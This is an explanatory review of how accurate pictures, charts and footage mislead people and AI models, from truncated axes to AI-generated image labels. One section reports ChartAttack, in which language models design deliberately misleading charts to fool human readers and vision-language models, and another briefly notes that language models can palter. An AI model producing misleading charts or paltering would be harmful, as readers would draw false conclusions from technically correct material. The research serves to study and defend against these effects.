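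Documents raise the same issue. *SynCred-Bench* (2026) is a set of 600 generated images that imitate credible forms such as official notices, certificates, receipts and screenshots. *SynCred-Bench* acknowledges that generated images need not contain false information, but for simplicity it treats them all as untrustworthy evidence. A generated receipt for a taxi ride might give the correct fare, date and route and still wrongly imply that the taxi company issued it. A detector that flags the receipt has found a problem with its origin, not necessarily with its contents.

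### One event or a kind of event

People who share a misleading picture sometimes say they never meant it as a record. In *The polarized image*, Arielli (2019) distinguishes pictures that refer to one event from pictures that stand for a kind of event. A stock photograph of friends laughing in a bar can illustrate nightlife in Berlin or Seattle, and nobody complains that it was taken elsewhere.

During Germany's 2017 election campaign, the right-wing party Alternative for Germany (AfD) circulated a picture of men harassing a woman, with a caption asking people to remember New Year's Eve, a reference to the assaults on women in Cologne at the end of 2015. The photograph came from Egypt in 2011, and someone had replaced the woman with a model. A party spokesperson answered that the advertisement never said the scene was in Cologne, and that "what counts is that it's getting the right message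 over".

An activist on the other side of politics, who opposed Donald Trump's immigration policy, made a similar defence after posting a photograph of a small boy in a cage with the words "Kids in cages". The cage was part of a protest, but many commentators and press agencies took the picture as evidence of conditions at the border. The activist later conceded that the picture was misleading, but defended sharing it because the protest had "staged what is actually happening at the border".

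Arielli considers such defences weak, because viewers take a photograph as evidence unless a caption or the context tells them otherwise. He uses the term "emblematic evidence" for this double use, in which a picture persuades because it looks like a record, but the person sharing it takes responsibility for it only as a symbol. Political loyalty makes it easier to confuse symbol and record, since someone who already sees Cairo and Cologne as instances of the same threat may feel that the difference between them hardly matters.

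Alamgir's description of his flood picture as a "symbolic image" resembles these defences, although he gave it openly when asked and the disaster was real. The description fits generated pictures better than misattributed photographs, because a generated picture does not record some other event. But most readers would have needed the description when they first saw the picture.

Even with a clear label, a symbolic picture may be accurate only by a weak standard. An encyclopedia drawing of an eagle, for example, need not match any eagle that ever lived. One proposal is that such a picture is accurate if at least one normal scene of the relevant kind would look like it. By that standard, a generated picture of boats among half-submerged houses is accurate if such a scene would be normal in that kind of flood. The picture could be accurate even if most affected families had only ankle-deep water,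 so a reader who took it as typical would be relying on what it implies.

This often doesn't matter. AlphaGalileo's *AI images are not fake photographs* describes a stir in the Norwegian press after the public broadcaster NRK illustrated a brief item with a generated image of power lines. Unless the item was about particular pylons, the image could probably have misled readers only about who or what made it.

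The same article discusses the harder case of Brian Walski, a war photographer who lost his job for combining separate frames into one picture. The researcher Liv Hausken suggests that Walski could have explained the picture as showing the situation "Not that second, but at that moment." Viewers could then have judged it as a summary, when they would otherwise naturally have taken it as a record of one instant.

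### Who does the misleading

Someone may be responsible for a misleading picture even if nobody lied. Users are the easiest to blame because they decide how to present a picture. Someone who sends an insurer a generated photograph of a damaged roof, knowing that the roof is intact, is lying under either account above. If the roof is damaged in that way, only the claim that a camera recorded it is false. Someone who forwards the picture in good faith isn't lying but may still mislead the next viewer.

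Developers usually don't see the individual pictures people generate, but they choose where those pictures appear. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Google removed an image generator from Google Earth in 2026 after people spread misleading reconstructions made with it. Those images could mislead without anyone at Google believing or asserting anything about those places. People use Google Earth to look at real locations, so an invented view shown there implies that the place really looks that way, which it wouldn't imply in a drawing program. A company can foresee this and label generated images or keep them separate from real ones.

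It is less clear whether the system itself can mislead as a person does. Viebahn and García-Carpintero both require a liar to believe that what they communicate is false, so a generator without beliefs cannot lie. A multimodal system that also writes seems closer to a speaker, since a user can ask how it knows something and receive a defence or a retraction. But for Viebahn, commitment is a responsibility that someone takes on intentionally, and giving the right reply doesn't show that a system has taken it on. Researchers can still measure whether the system's answers leave people with false beliefs, including whether language models palter (mislead with true statements).

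A generated picture may not even have content before someone uses it. Many philosophers hold that a picture depicts a thing only if its maker intended it to. Masotti argues that generated images are strong counterexamples, and that we must accept depiction without intention, find a different intention that explains what these images depict, or conclude that they depict nothing. On the last view, an unused output would be neither accurate nor inaccurate.

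An image may be able to depict something without a human intention behind that particular image. A traffic camera's photographs are meant to match whatever passes in front of the lens because that is the camera's function, even though nobody chooses each shot. A generator built to reconstruct satellite views of real places could have a similar function, and its pictures could fail to match those places. When a general-purpose generator is asked for "a flooded town", its picture has no particular town to match until someone presents it as a picture of one.

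That may happen long after the picture was made. Arielli describes how digital images lose the information that connected them to their source as people copy them again and again. If Alamgir's flood picture lost his comment and ended up in a school presentation about Chattogram, the pupils might believe someone had photographed those houses. Their teacher would not have lied, but could have prevented the mistake by checking where the picture came from.

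## Experiments with charts drawn from correct data

A chart's accuracy leaves less room for dispute than a photograph's, because anyone with the underlying table can check every bar and point, while people can disagree about which scene a photograph of a flood should match. Researchers can also draw two charts from the same table that differ in one design choice, show each to a different group, and ask both groups the same question. The right answer is in the table, so if one group makes clearly more mistakes, the design is the likely cause.

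A chart is data-faithful if its underlying numbers are correct and unchanged. It may still be inaccurate, because software can draw bars of the wrong size from correct numbers. Researchers use "misleader" for a feature of a chart's design or wording that leads readers to a wrong conclusion.

### How a 4% difference can look like 100%

Suppose a shop sold 50 bicycles last year and 52 this year. On a bar chart whose axis starts at zero, the second bar is 4% taller than the first. If the axis starts at 48, the bars have heights of 2 and 4, so the second is twice as tall. Every label is correct, and a careful reader can recover both numbers. Someone who only compares the bars will think sales doubled.

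In 1983, the statistician Edward Tufte proposed a measure for this called the lie factor, which is the size of an effect in the graphic divided by its size in the data. Here it is 100% divided by 4%, or 25. An honest chart should have a lie factor of about 1, in keeping with a principle Tufte called graphical integrity, which *A Lie Reveals the Truth* (2019) describes as matching visual proportions to the true proportions of the data.

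For two bars, the lie factor depends only on the first value, *a*, and the start of the axis, *s*. It equals *a*/(*a* − *s*). Raising the start of the axis shortens both bars by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same while the first bar shrinks.

| Axis starts at | Bar heights | Apparent difference | Lie factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 and 52 | 4% | 1 |
| 25 | 25 and 27 | 8% | 2 |
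| 40 | 10 and 12 | 20% | 5 |
| 48 | 2 and 4 | 100% | 25 |

A chart with a lie factor of 1 can still mislead readers. The software company Tableau (2020) gives the example of body temperature, where 37°C is normal and 38°C is a fever. On an axis that starts at zero, the two readings differ by less than 3%, so the fever is barely visible. Tableau also criticises a *National Review* chart of average global temperature whose axis started at 0°F, which hid a rise of about a degree that matters a great deal.

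For temperature, the lie factor depends on the unit. Bars for 37°C and 38°C on an axis starting at 36°C have a lie factor of 37. Relabeling the same bars in Fahrenheit raises it to about 55, because zero is in a different place on that scale. The measure therefore makes sense only for quantities with a true zero, such as sales. Even then, it describes only the drawing, and finding out what readers believe takes an experiment.

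### Which misleaders leave a chart accurate

Many common misleaders leave every value in its correct, labelled position. Others change the drawing so that it no longer matches the numbers.

| Misleader | Likely wrong conclusion | Can the chart be literally accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated axis | A small difference is large | Yes, with correct labels |
| Inverted axis | A rise is a fall | Yes, with correct labels |
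| Dual axes | Two series are related, or the lower one is higher | Yes, with correct labels |
| Logarithmic axis | A large difference is small | Yes, with correct labels |
| Line joining separate categories | There is a trend | Yes |
| Bubbles scaled by radius | A doubling is a quadrupling | Only if a key explains the scaling |
| Three-dimensional effects | Nearer parts are larger | Disputed |
| Bars out of proportion to their values | The ratios between values are different | No |

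An inverted axis puts larger numbers lower on the page. *Decision making with visualizations* mentions a controversial Reuters chart that used one to show firearm murders and Florida's "Stand Your Ground" law. A reader who missed the labels would mistake an increase in murders for a decrease. On a logarithmic axis, each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor, so if the axis starts at 1, the bar for 100 is only twice as tall as the bar for 10.

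Dual axes give each series its own scale. *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks* (Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues, 2023) examined how people on Twitter used charts about COVID-19 in arguments. One post compared Kansas counties with and without mask mandates. The axis for counties with mandates ran from 15 to 25 cases per 100,000 people, and the axis for the others ran from 4 to 14, so a rate of 20 on the first axis sat lower than a rate of 10 on the second. Counties with mandates had more cases, but their line was lower, and the person who posted the chart used it to argue for masks.

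Bars drawn out of proportion are different because no ordinary axis could make them correct. For example, if bars correctly labelled 50, 52 and 54 have heights of 2, 4 and 3, the bar for 54 is shorter than the bar for 52.

Three-dimensional charts are harder to classify. In a tilted pie chart, slices at the front take up more of the page than equal slices at the back. The chart could be called accurate because it is a correct perspective drawing of a correctly divided disc, or inaccurate because people read it for the data, which the areas on the page no longer match. The second view is stronger when the chart has no printed values, since readers then have little to go on except the apparent sizes.

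### What people conclude from distorted charts

In *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations*, Pandey and colleagues (2015) ran an early experiment on how much such designs mislead people. They counted a chart as deceptive if it could create a belief that differed from its actual message, whether or not anyone intended it to. The experiment had 330 participants, according to Ezera's (2016) summary for the charting company Infogram, *Study Asks, How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?*

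The researchers made ordinary and distorted versions of the same charts. Truncated axes, misleading bubble sizes and stretched line charts can exaggerate or understate a difference, so for these the researchers asked how much something had changed or differed. An inverted axis can reverse the message, so for that design they asked what had happened. The distorted charts led to major misinterpretations, and Ezera calls the effects "rather large". Si notes in a course assignment about the experiment that, among the designs that exaggerate, the line chart had the biggest effect, followed by the bars and then the bubbles.

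Lisnic and colleagues cite later work in which distorted axes had a limited effect that depended on context, especially among people used to working with data.

Correct text beside a chart doesn't necessarily stop people from misreading the chart. *Interpretations of Data in Ethical vs. Unethical Data Visualizations* (O'Brien, 2017) showed 256 people a chart with an accurate explanatory paragraph. Half saw distorted charts and half saw ordinary ones. Those with distorted charts still misinterpreted the information, so an illustrated answer can mislead through its chart even when its sentences are right. Because both groups had the paragraph, the comparison can't establish how much it helped.

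### When language models design the charts

*ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could design misleading charts, as people did in the earlier experiments. Its system takes a bar or line chart, a question about it and the correct answer. A language model chooses from 11 misleading design techniques, changes the chart's design and predicts the wrong answer a reader will give. The data values stay the same, and ordinary plotting software draws the result. Most of these designs can be literally accurate, but one of the 11 techniques draws bars or points out of scale.

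Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues tested the charts on 48 participants, split into two equal groups. Both groups first answered questions about 25 correct charts, with similar accuracies of 85.2% and 88.3%. One group then saw 30 more correct charts, while the other saw 30 misleading ones. Accuracy was 88.3% with the correct charts and 71.9% with the misleading ones. Participants with a bachelor's degree did not do significantly better than those who had finished only high school.

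Three of the 30 misleading charts were inaccurate because their bars or points were drawn out of scale. Even if everyone had misread those three and nobody had misread their correct versions, they would explain at most 10 of the 16.4 percentage points lost, so other designs must have caused the rest. But three more charts used 3D effects, and if those also count as inaccurate, the six together could explain the whole loss.

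The experiment was too small to rank the misleaders for human readers, because each appeared on only one to five charts. The statistical analysis also estimated a single effect of misleading charts across all designs, so the separate figures for each misleader partly reflect how hard the questions were.

### How AI models read the same charts

People also ask AI models to explain charts, so a model that misreads a chart can pass the mistake on. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues tested 19 vision-language models, which read images and text and answer in text. They counted a numerical answer as correct if it was within 5% of the true value. On charts from the main dataset, which uses sources such as the World Bank, accuracy fell by 17.2 percentage points on average, with losses ranging from 4.4 to 26.6 points. On two other collections, the average losses were 11.5 and 12.3 points.

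Models that read ordinary charts well often lost more accuracy, partly because they had more correct answers to lose. Several models that scored 80% to 86% on ordinary charts dropped by 22 to 27 percentage points, while the weakest model family, which scored 28% to 44%, dropped by 4 to 10 points.

The losses on the main dataset also varied greatly by misleader. The last column below gives the share of originally correct answers that changed to the wrong answer the chart's designer intended.

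| Misleader | Change in accuracy (points) | Changed to the intended wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate stacking | −41.5 | 20.0% |
| Three-dimensional effects | −30.6 | 10.7% |
| Inverted axis | −19.4 | 15.6% |
| Logarithmic axis | −18.8 | 6.9% |
| Values drawn out of scale | −18.8 | 9.6% |
| Inappropriate line chart | −9.0 | 6.5% |
| Dual axes | −1.4 | 10.9% |
| Ineffective colours | +0.4 | 1.2% |

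Stacking caused the largest loss on this dataset. It puts many categories on top of one another in a single bar, so a reader has to subtract one level from another to find a value. On the other two datasets, 3D effects caused the largest losses, at 55.1 and 61.4 points.

A reader may answer a question about a chart wrongly because the chart is misleading or because it is merely hard to read. On the main dataset, only 29.5% of the new errors matched the intended wrong answer. The rest may include other false conclusions as well as plain confusion. In one of the other collections, 3D effects lowered accuracy by 55.1 points, but only 4.2% of originally correct answers changed to the intended wrong one, so the 3D bars seem to have caused errors mainly by making values hard to read. An inverted axis is a better example of a misleader because a reader can easily draw a definite but false conclusion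 from it.

Charts were only slightly more misleading when the language model chose the designs than when they were chosen at random. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues compared the model's charts with ones that used the same number of randomly chosen misleaders. For the one reader model they tested this way, accuracy fell by 25.3 points with the language model's choices and 22.7 points with the random ones. A chart with an inverted axis or 3D bars often looks the same however the design was chosen. The language model's choices were more misleading mainly where it had to pick a number, such as the starting value of a truncated axis. This suggests that most of the harm comes from well-known designs that people can already apply by hand, although a model could apply them to far more charts.

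The losses for both humans and AI models probably overstate what the same misleaders would do to charts picked at random, because of how the researchers selected the material. They first distorted a large set of charts with simple rules and gave them to three models. They kept a case only if most of the models answered correctly with the original chart and incorrectly with the distorted one, and 17.9% of cases passed. Before this filtering, the distortions had reduced accuracy by 10.4 points on average. The later tests used new designs, but on charts and questions from the filtered set.

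Other features of the experiment could have made people more careful than usual. The instructions recommended spending about a minute on each chart, and no headline or post suggested what the answer should be. The experiment also covered only bar and line charts. These make up 49% of the real misleading charts in MisViz, a collection for testing whether models can spot misleading charts.

### Why the question matters

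Truncated axes are perhaps the best-known misleader, but before the filtering they did not reduce the three models' accuracy. One likely reason is that many questions asked for a value or for the larger of two values. Starting the axis at 48 does not change which bar is taller, and a model can still read both numbers from the labels. Truncation mainly affects how large the difference looks to a reader.

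In *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested the impressions that ten models formed from charts. They made 800 pairs of charts, each with a faithful and a misleading version of the same data. For a truncated bar chart, they asked how large the difference between two bars was and offered seven answers in order of size. The score is how much the misleading version increases a model's error, measured in steps on the seven-point scale. If the right answer is 3, and a model chooses 4 for the faithful chart and 6 for the misleading one, its error grows from one step to three, so the score is 2.

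On this test, truncated axes misled some models slightly. The average score was 0.38 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.66 for one version of Qwen3-VL, an open model, but almost zero for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Inverted axes had a much larger effect. Eight of the ten models had average scores between 1.97 and 2.61, enough to turn a moderate increase into no change or a decrease. The other two, both Gemini models, scored 0.18 and 0.39.

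Three-dimensional effects had almost no influence here, although they were among the most damaging in ChartAttack. Mahbub and colleagues asked about relative sizes in pie and ring charts, whereas the models in ChartAttack often had to read values from 3D bars. The strength of a misleader therefore varies, and a result for one type of chart and question may not hold for another.

Results can also change between versions of the same test. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025) found that stretching or flattening a line chart significantly changed the answers of nine out of ten models. The 2026 version, which used a partly different set of models and a larger set of charts, found a significant change for only one model. Most of the models in both versions date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be harder to mislead.

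Mahbub and colleagues also had models write out a chart's data and axis settings before answering. This improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score over all eight kinds of misleader from 0.099 to 0.024. The unchanged image already contained the information needed for a better answer, but the model had relied too much on the chart's appearance.

### Misleading charts that nobody requested

ChartAttack measures what happens when someone deliberately asks for a misleading chart. It does not measure how often AI chart tools mislead people who want an honest one, as most users do. A limited search found no measurements of this from 2026, though some may exist. A useful test would give the tools ordinary requests and compare what readers conclude from the charts with what the source tables support.

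Such charts can easily arise by accident. Plotting software often fits the vertical axis of a line chart to the data, so a rise from 50 to 52 may fill the whole frame unless someone changes the setting. Human designers also mislead unintentionally. *True (VIS) Lies* (Blasilli and Angelini, 2026) lists a preference for attractive designs, ignorance of good practice and lack of space among the causes.

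Charts shared online give some idea of how common these designs are outside the laboratory. Lisnic and colleagues collected Twitter posts about COVID-19 from May 2020 to September 2021, before people commonly used AI to draw charts. Of the 9,958 posts with relevant charts, only 12% had charts that broke common design rules. The most frequent violations were dual axes and the use of area or 3D shapes to show quantities. Truncated and inverted axes were rare.

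### Good charts with bad arguments

Lisnic and colleagues then checked whether these violations were more common in posts whose text contained reasoning errors, such as drawing a general conclusion from one convenient example. Charts broke design rules in 11% of the posts with reasoning errors and 13% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Misreading the chart was the least common error. In most cases the chart was well designed, and the problem was the selection of data or the claim made about the chart.

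One post compared COVID-19 cases in the United States in July and August 2020 with the same weeks of 2021, after vaccination had begun. Cases were higher in 2021, and the author concluded that the vaccination campaign had failed. The chart left out the first half of 2021, when cases fell sharply as vaccines were first distributed. Another post pointed out that Iceland, where many people were vaccinated, had 119 times as many cases as Nigeria, where few were. Lisnic and colleagues note that Iceland also did more than 200 times as many tests per person, so the comparison is weak evidence about vaccines.

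A third chart came from a report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on an outbreak in Barnstable County, Massachusetts. It correctly showed that most of the people with COVID-19 were vaccinated. Someone posted it as evidence that vaccinated people were "super-spreaders". The chart left out how many people in the population were vaccinated.

For example, suppose a town has 900 vaccinated and 100 unvaccinated residents, and 5% of the vaccinated residents and 20% of the unvaccinated ones fall ill. The town then has 45 vaccinated patients and 20 unvaccinated ones. A chart of patients would correctly show that 69% were vaccinated, even though a vaccinated resident was only a quarter as likely to fall ill. Adding the size of each group would reverse the conclusion many readers draw, so leaving it out is a misleading omission by the test described earlier.

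Weak reasoning can lead people to a true belief. A quarter of the posts with reasoning errors supported accepted ways of preventing or treating the disease. In one post, the writer argued that vaccines worked because a chart showed only one death among 102,000 vaccinated people. The chart can't establish this without a figure for unvaccinated people, but other studies have shown that the vaccines are effective.

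Lisnic and colleagues judged posts by their text because people could not agree on which charts were deceptive. When four people rated 400 posts, their agreement was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reducing the ratings to a choice between deceptive and not deceptive raised it only to 0.35. The text shows how the person posting the chart interpreted it, or wanted others to, but not what readers believed. Readers may have misunderstood a chart that the post described correctly, or recognized that a post's argument was bad.

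These findings differ sharply from those of an earlier survey of 1,143 charts that people had tagged as misleading. According to Lisnic and colleagues, 57% of those charts had problems of design or perception, and only 7% were faithfully plotted but had a misleading message. The difference is probably due in part to how each study found its charts. People who tag misleading charts are likelier to notice a strange axis than a missing comparison, which leaves no visible sign. Design tricks will therefore tend to look more important in collections built from such tags than they are in ordinary use.

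Lisnic and colleagues use the term "vulnerable visualizations" for accurate charts that lack the context needed to prevent a likely misreading. Many of these come from respected sources, and 58% of the charts in posts that argued for an opinion were screenshots of existing charts from reputable organisations. The text of the report on Barnstable County included a warning that vaccinated people would make up a larger share of cases as more of the population was vaccinated, but people shared the chart without that warning. Lisnic and colleagues recommend showing the population's vaccination rate in the chart itself, so that a screenshot would include it.

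## Experiments with pictures beside true and false claims

The COVID-19 charts that people shared on Twitter had some bearing on the arguments beside them, but many pictures relate to a claim without providing any evidence for or against it. Psychologists call these pictures nonprobative. For example, a news item about turtles usually comes with a photograph of a turtle, and an AI system can add one to any answer that mentions turtles. In many experiments, nonprobative pictures have slightly changed what people believe, even though they seem harmless, especially beside a true sentence.

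### Photographs that prove nothing

In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed students the names of 80 celebrities, half of them with a photograph of the person at work. One photograph showed John Key, then New Zealand's prime minister, at a podium with a flag behind him. Some students had about three seconds to judge the claim "This famous person is alive", and others judged "This famous person is dead". Photographs made students more likely to answer "true", mainly when they didn't know the name well.

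The same photographs had this effect on both claims. A picture of someone at a podium might reasonably suggest that the person is alive, but it can't also be evidence that they are dead. Newman and colleagues concluded that the photographs made people more willing to accept whichever claim they were judging. They called this "truthiness", the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for truth that comes from the gut.

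The first experiment had 92 students in New Zealand, and a repeat with 48 in Canada found the same pattern. In a third experiment, a short written description of the photograph had about the same effect as the photograph, so trust in cameras can't fully explain the results. The fourth used trivia, such as the claim that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. Students were more likely to believe this claim when it appeared beside a photograph of macadamia nuts.

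One explanation is that a picture makes a claim easier to think about, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Another is that they search the picture for evidence for the claim. In a follow-up, Newman, Garry and colleagues asked a few people to think aloud (*Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, 2015), and one accepted the macadamia claim because the nuts "kind of look like peaches".

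The effect is small. In *The Photo-Truthiness Effect*, King-Nyberg (2025) reviewed earlier studies and put the typical difference at about a fifth of a standard deviation, but warned that publication bias may have inflated that estimate. In one of King-Nyberg's own experiments, 202 students judged 66% of claims true with a photograph and 63% without one. Repetition mattered much more. Students who had read the claims earlier in the session judged 73% of them true, compared with 56% among students seeing them for the first time.

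These photographs moved people's answers towards "true" for both true and false claims, with no consistent effect on how well people told the two apart. A decorative picture beside a true sentence therefore nudges readers towards a correct belief, though for a bad reason. The risk is greater in a long answer that contains one error, because a picture beside the error could make it more believable too.

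### When the effect disappears

The follow-up experiments also tested photographs unrelated to the claim, such as a lizard beside a statement about thermometers. These made claims slightly less believable when all the other claims a participant saw had no photograph, but made no difference when some of the other claims had related photographs.

In the last two experiments, with 301 people each, every participant saw only one type of claim: all with related photographs, all with unrelated ones, or all without any. Related photographs no longer made people more likely to answer "true". On the researchers' scale for that tendency, related photographs had added 0.16 or 0.17 when each participant saw a mix of types, but here the estimate was −0.02, with a margin of error from −0.11 to 0.07. Newman and colleagues infer that a picture makes a claim feel easy only in comparison with claims that lack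 one.

If that is right, an AI system that illustrates every sentence may gain little credibility from its pictures. A system that illustrates only some claims could make those claims seem more credible than the rest, and readers would have no reason to notice. The choice of picture also matters. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) tested comparisons, such as whether the price of shrimp would increase more than the price of rose. King-Nyberg reports that people were more likely to accept the comparison when they saw a photograph of the first item, and less likely when they saw one of the second.

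Other researchers have not found the basic effect. In *A Picture Corrects a Thousand Words*, Pulm, Gast and Rummel (2024) found no bias towards "true", either immediately or 48 hours later. This conflicts with *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013), in which the bias lasted for 48 hours. King-Nyberg also had one null result, with 275 students, and attributes it to a sample too small to detect such a weak effect reliably.

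Pictures also had little effect in experiments on correcting mistaken beliefs. In *Pictures Are Not Always Worth a Thousand Words*, Whitehead, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave people corrections such as that encephalitis is an inflammation of the brain, not the liver. A picture of a liver did not weaken the correction, and a picture of a brain did not strengthen it, even two weeks later. Across six experiments, text alone corrected people just as well. Decorative pictures seem to have little influence when the text states the facts clearly.

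### Faithful footage and judgments of intent

Unlike a decorative photograph, footage of an event adds relevant information, and the way it presents that information can affect conclusions that nobody has stated. Slow motion is a good test of this because it keeps every recorded frame and changes only how long each one stays on the screen.

In 2016, the psychologist Eugene Caruso and colleagues published experiments with real surveillance footage of an alleged murder. In three of them, slow motion consistently made the attacker's actions seem more intentional to viewers, according to the University of Virginia's *Study video evidence may be misleading*. This was partly because viewers felt that the attacker had more time to act, even when they knew how many seconds had really passed, according to the researchers' summary (reprinted in Bownds, 2016, *Slow motion increases perceived intent*).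 In four other experiments with 2,737 people, letting viewers watch at normal speed as well as in slow motion reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Stating the true speed may therefore not be enough, because a viewer can know that an attack took two seconds and still judge it as if it had taken eight. Similarly, correct axis labels may not stop readers from judging a chart by its bars.

Evidence from football is mixed. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that referees chose harsher sanctions after watching slow-motion clips, most clearly for high-impact tackles. In *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, Mather and Breivik (2020) tested 80 elite English officials on 60 incidents from foreign leagues. The officials judged contact deliberate in 53.8% of cases at quarter speed and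 56.3% at normal speed. The difference was not statistically significant and ran in the opposite direction from Caruso's.

Slow motion still affected the officials' decisions, making incidents that had earned a yellow card seem less serious and those that had earned a red card seem more serious, so the two became easier to tell apart. That looks more like an improvement than a bias. But each clip lasted six seconds at either speed, so the slow version covered only a second and a half of play, and the officials may have been responding partly to the missing build-up.

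Mather and Breivik also point out that Caruso's sport experiment used a single clip of an American football tackle and non-expert participants. Slow motion can evidently increase perceived intent, but the football results give no reason to expect this in every setting or for every kind of viewer.

The position of the camera can matter too. In *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage*, Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019) staged an incident in which one person bumped into another. They filmed it at the same time with a camera on the chest of the person who did the bumping and a stationary camera three metres away. On a scale from 1 to 7, viewers of the chest camera's footage rated the bump 2.66 for intent, and viewers of the stationary camera's footage rated it 3.25. A repeat with different actors gave 2.79 and 3.58.

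Turner and colleagues think the reason is that a body camera rarely shows the person wearing it. To test this, they filmed deliberate acts such as kicking over a bin. Viewers rated the acts 6.40 for intent when they watched footage from the stationary camera, but 4.97 when they watched footage from a body camera that didn't show the wearer. When the wearer's arms or feet were visible, the rating was 6.46.

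This experiment is especially useful because we know the actors meant to do what they did, so the viewers who gave the lower ratings were further from the truth. Turner and colleagues also used footage of real police shootings. The two cameras again led to different judgments, but nobody can say which group was closer to the officer's actual state of mind. If people judge an event differently after seeing two accurate views of it, at least one view has influenced them, but we need independent knowledge of the facts to tell which one misled them.

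In a final experiment, 203 people who qualified for jury duty in Illinois read a police report about a driver who crashed after an officer knocked on the car window. Of those who read only the report, 73% would have charged the officer with assault, compared with 71% of those who also saw dashboard footage and 49% of those who also saw body camera footage. Yet people who read only the report gave the lowest ratings for intent, so perceived intent can't fully explain the decisions to charge. The researchers had not predicted this pattern.

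An image generated to illustrate a true account of such an incident also shows it from a particular viewpoint, even if the user doesn't specify one. Whether the officer's hands are in the frame could affect how readers judge the officer, although the text contains nothing about intent.

### What labels do to belief in a claim

Labels that read "AI-generated" are a common response to realistic synthetic pictures. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on how these labels affect belief. The 1,354 participants, about half from the United States and half from the European Union, all saw the same 24 simulated social media posts. There were six posts for each combination of a true or false claim and a human-made or generated image.

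The researchers took posts from fact-checking sites but found too few true claims with generated images, so they took false posts that had such images and rewrote the captions to be true. These posts resemble an AI system's illustrated answer, because the text is correct but the realistic picture beside it does not record anything real.

One group of participants saw no labels. A second group saw a label on every generated image. A third group saw labels that were wrong on one in three posts of each kind, so some generated images had no label and some human-made ones were marked as AI-generated. For each post, participants answered a yes-or-no question about its main claim and rated their confidence.

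The results best fit the explanation that people treated a label on an image as a judgment about whether the claim beside it was true. If labels had instead made people check claims more carefully, either all claims or only those beside labelled images, accuracy should have improved for both true and false claims. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none.

| Claim | Image | Effect of labels on belief in the claim | Effect on accuracy |
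|---|---|---|---|
| False | Generated | Less belief | Better |
| True | Generated | Less belief | Worse |
| False | Human-made | More belief | Worse |
| True | Human-made | No significant change | No significant change |

Participants correctly rejected false claims with generated images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But labeling also made other judgments less accurate. The odds ratios in the researchers' statistical model imply that belief in true claims with generated images fell by roughly five percentage points, and correct rejection of false claims with human-made images fell by roughly three.

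The second drawback may arise because people assume that a platform labels every suspect post, so a post without a label must be trustworthy. Labels may also draw attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as presenting a genuine photograph out of context. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Accuracy has a weakness as a measure, since someone who answers "false" to everything will get half of the posts right. Höltervennhoff and colleagues therefore also calculated sensitivity, which measures how well a person separates true claims from false ones. It is defined as

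*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of true claims the person believes and *F* is the share of false claims the person believes. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often has a sensitivity of 0, however trusting or suspicious they are.

Average sensitivity was low both without labels (0.47) and with them (0.41). At the participants' general level of suspicion, the difference corresponds to believing about 40% of true claims instead of 41%, and 25% of false ones instead of 24%. It was a twentieth of a standard deviation and barely reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.046). This is weak evidence that labels made people worse at judging claims, but the experiment gives no sign that labels made them better overall. The evidence for the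 separate gains and losses in the table is stronger.

Participants followed the labels without fully trusting them. In the group where every label was correct, 67% said they had noticed generated images without labels, and 49% thought some human-made images had been labeled by mistake. The questions may have prompted those answers. Even so, about three-quarters of the people who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms.

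The instructions described the task as identifying false claims, which probably made people more suspicious than usual. Outside an experiment, people may scroll past a post without asking whether it is true, and a label could then have more influence or none.

### Origin and impression

Readers can learn from an origin label only whether software generated a picture. If the generated flood scene that Anis Alamgir posted had carried one, they would have known that no camera had recorded those houses, but not how deep the water was for most families.

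Genuine photographs pose the reverse problem. Newman and Schwarz note in *Misinformed by images* that unaltered photographs can mislead by giving a slanted view or coming from a different event. A photograph of the only flooded street in a dry town would correctly carry no AI label. If viewers take the missing label as a sign of reliability, as participants in the experiment seemed to do, accurate labelling could make that photograph more misleading.

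Some researchers separate labels about process, which describe how an image was made, from labels about harm, which warn that it may mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) summarises experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues that compared the two. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post. Warnings about harm, alone or combined with information about origin, were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

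As Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out, those experiments used only images that were both generated and misleading. A participant who distrusted every labelled post would therefore always be right, so the results can't establish whether people understood what a process label meant. A harm label indicates what matters, whether the picture misleads, but someone has to compare the picture with the facts before applying it, whereas a platform can apply a process label without knowing anything about the event.

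The wording of a process label can also suggest too much. LeeYouk and Karahalios describe work by Altay and Gilardi in which headlines labelled as AI-generated lost credibility partly because readers assumed that AI had written the whole article. Their own system lets creators mark which regions of an image AI generated and explain why, and viewers can blur those regions. In a study with 15 creators and 15 viewers, the viewers found this information useful for judging trustworthiness, but those who liked the disclosure did not always trust what the picture showed. This is sensible, because a creator can be completely open about how they made a misleading picture.

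### False beliefs beyond the caption

In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) tested which generated images are the most persuasive. They collected 20 generated images, wrote a false headline for each, and mixed these with 20 true headlines and real photographs. The 212 participants rated how realistic each image looked and how strongly it supported its headline, and then how much they believed the headline.

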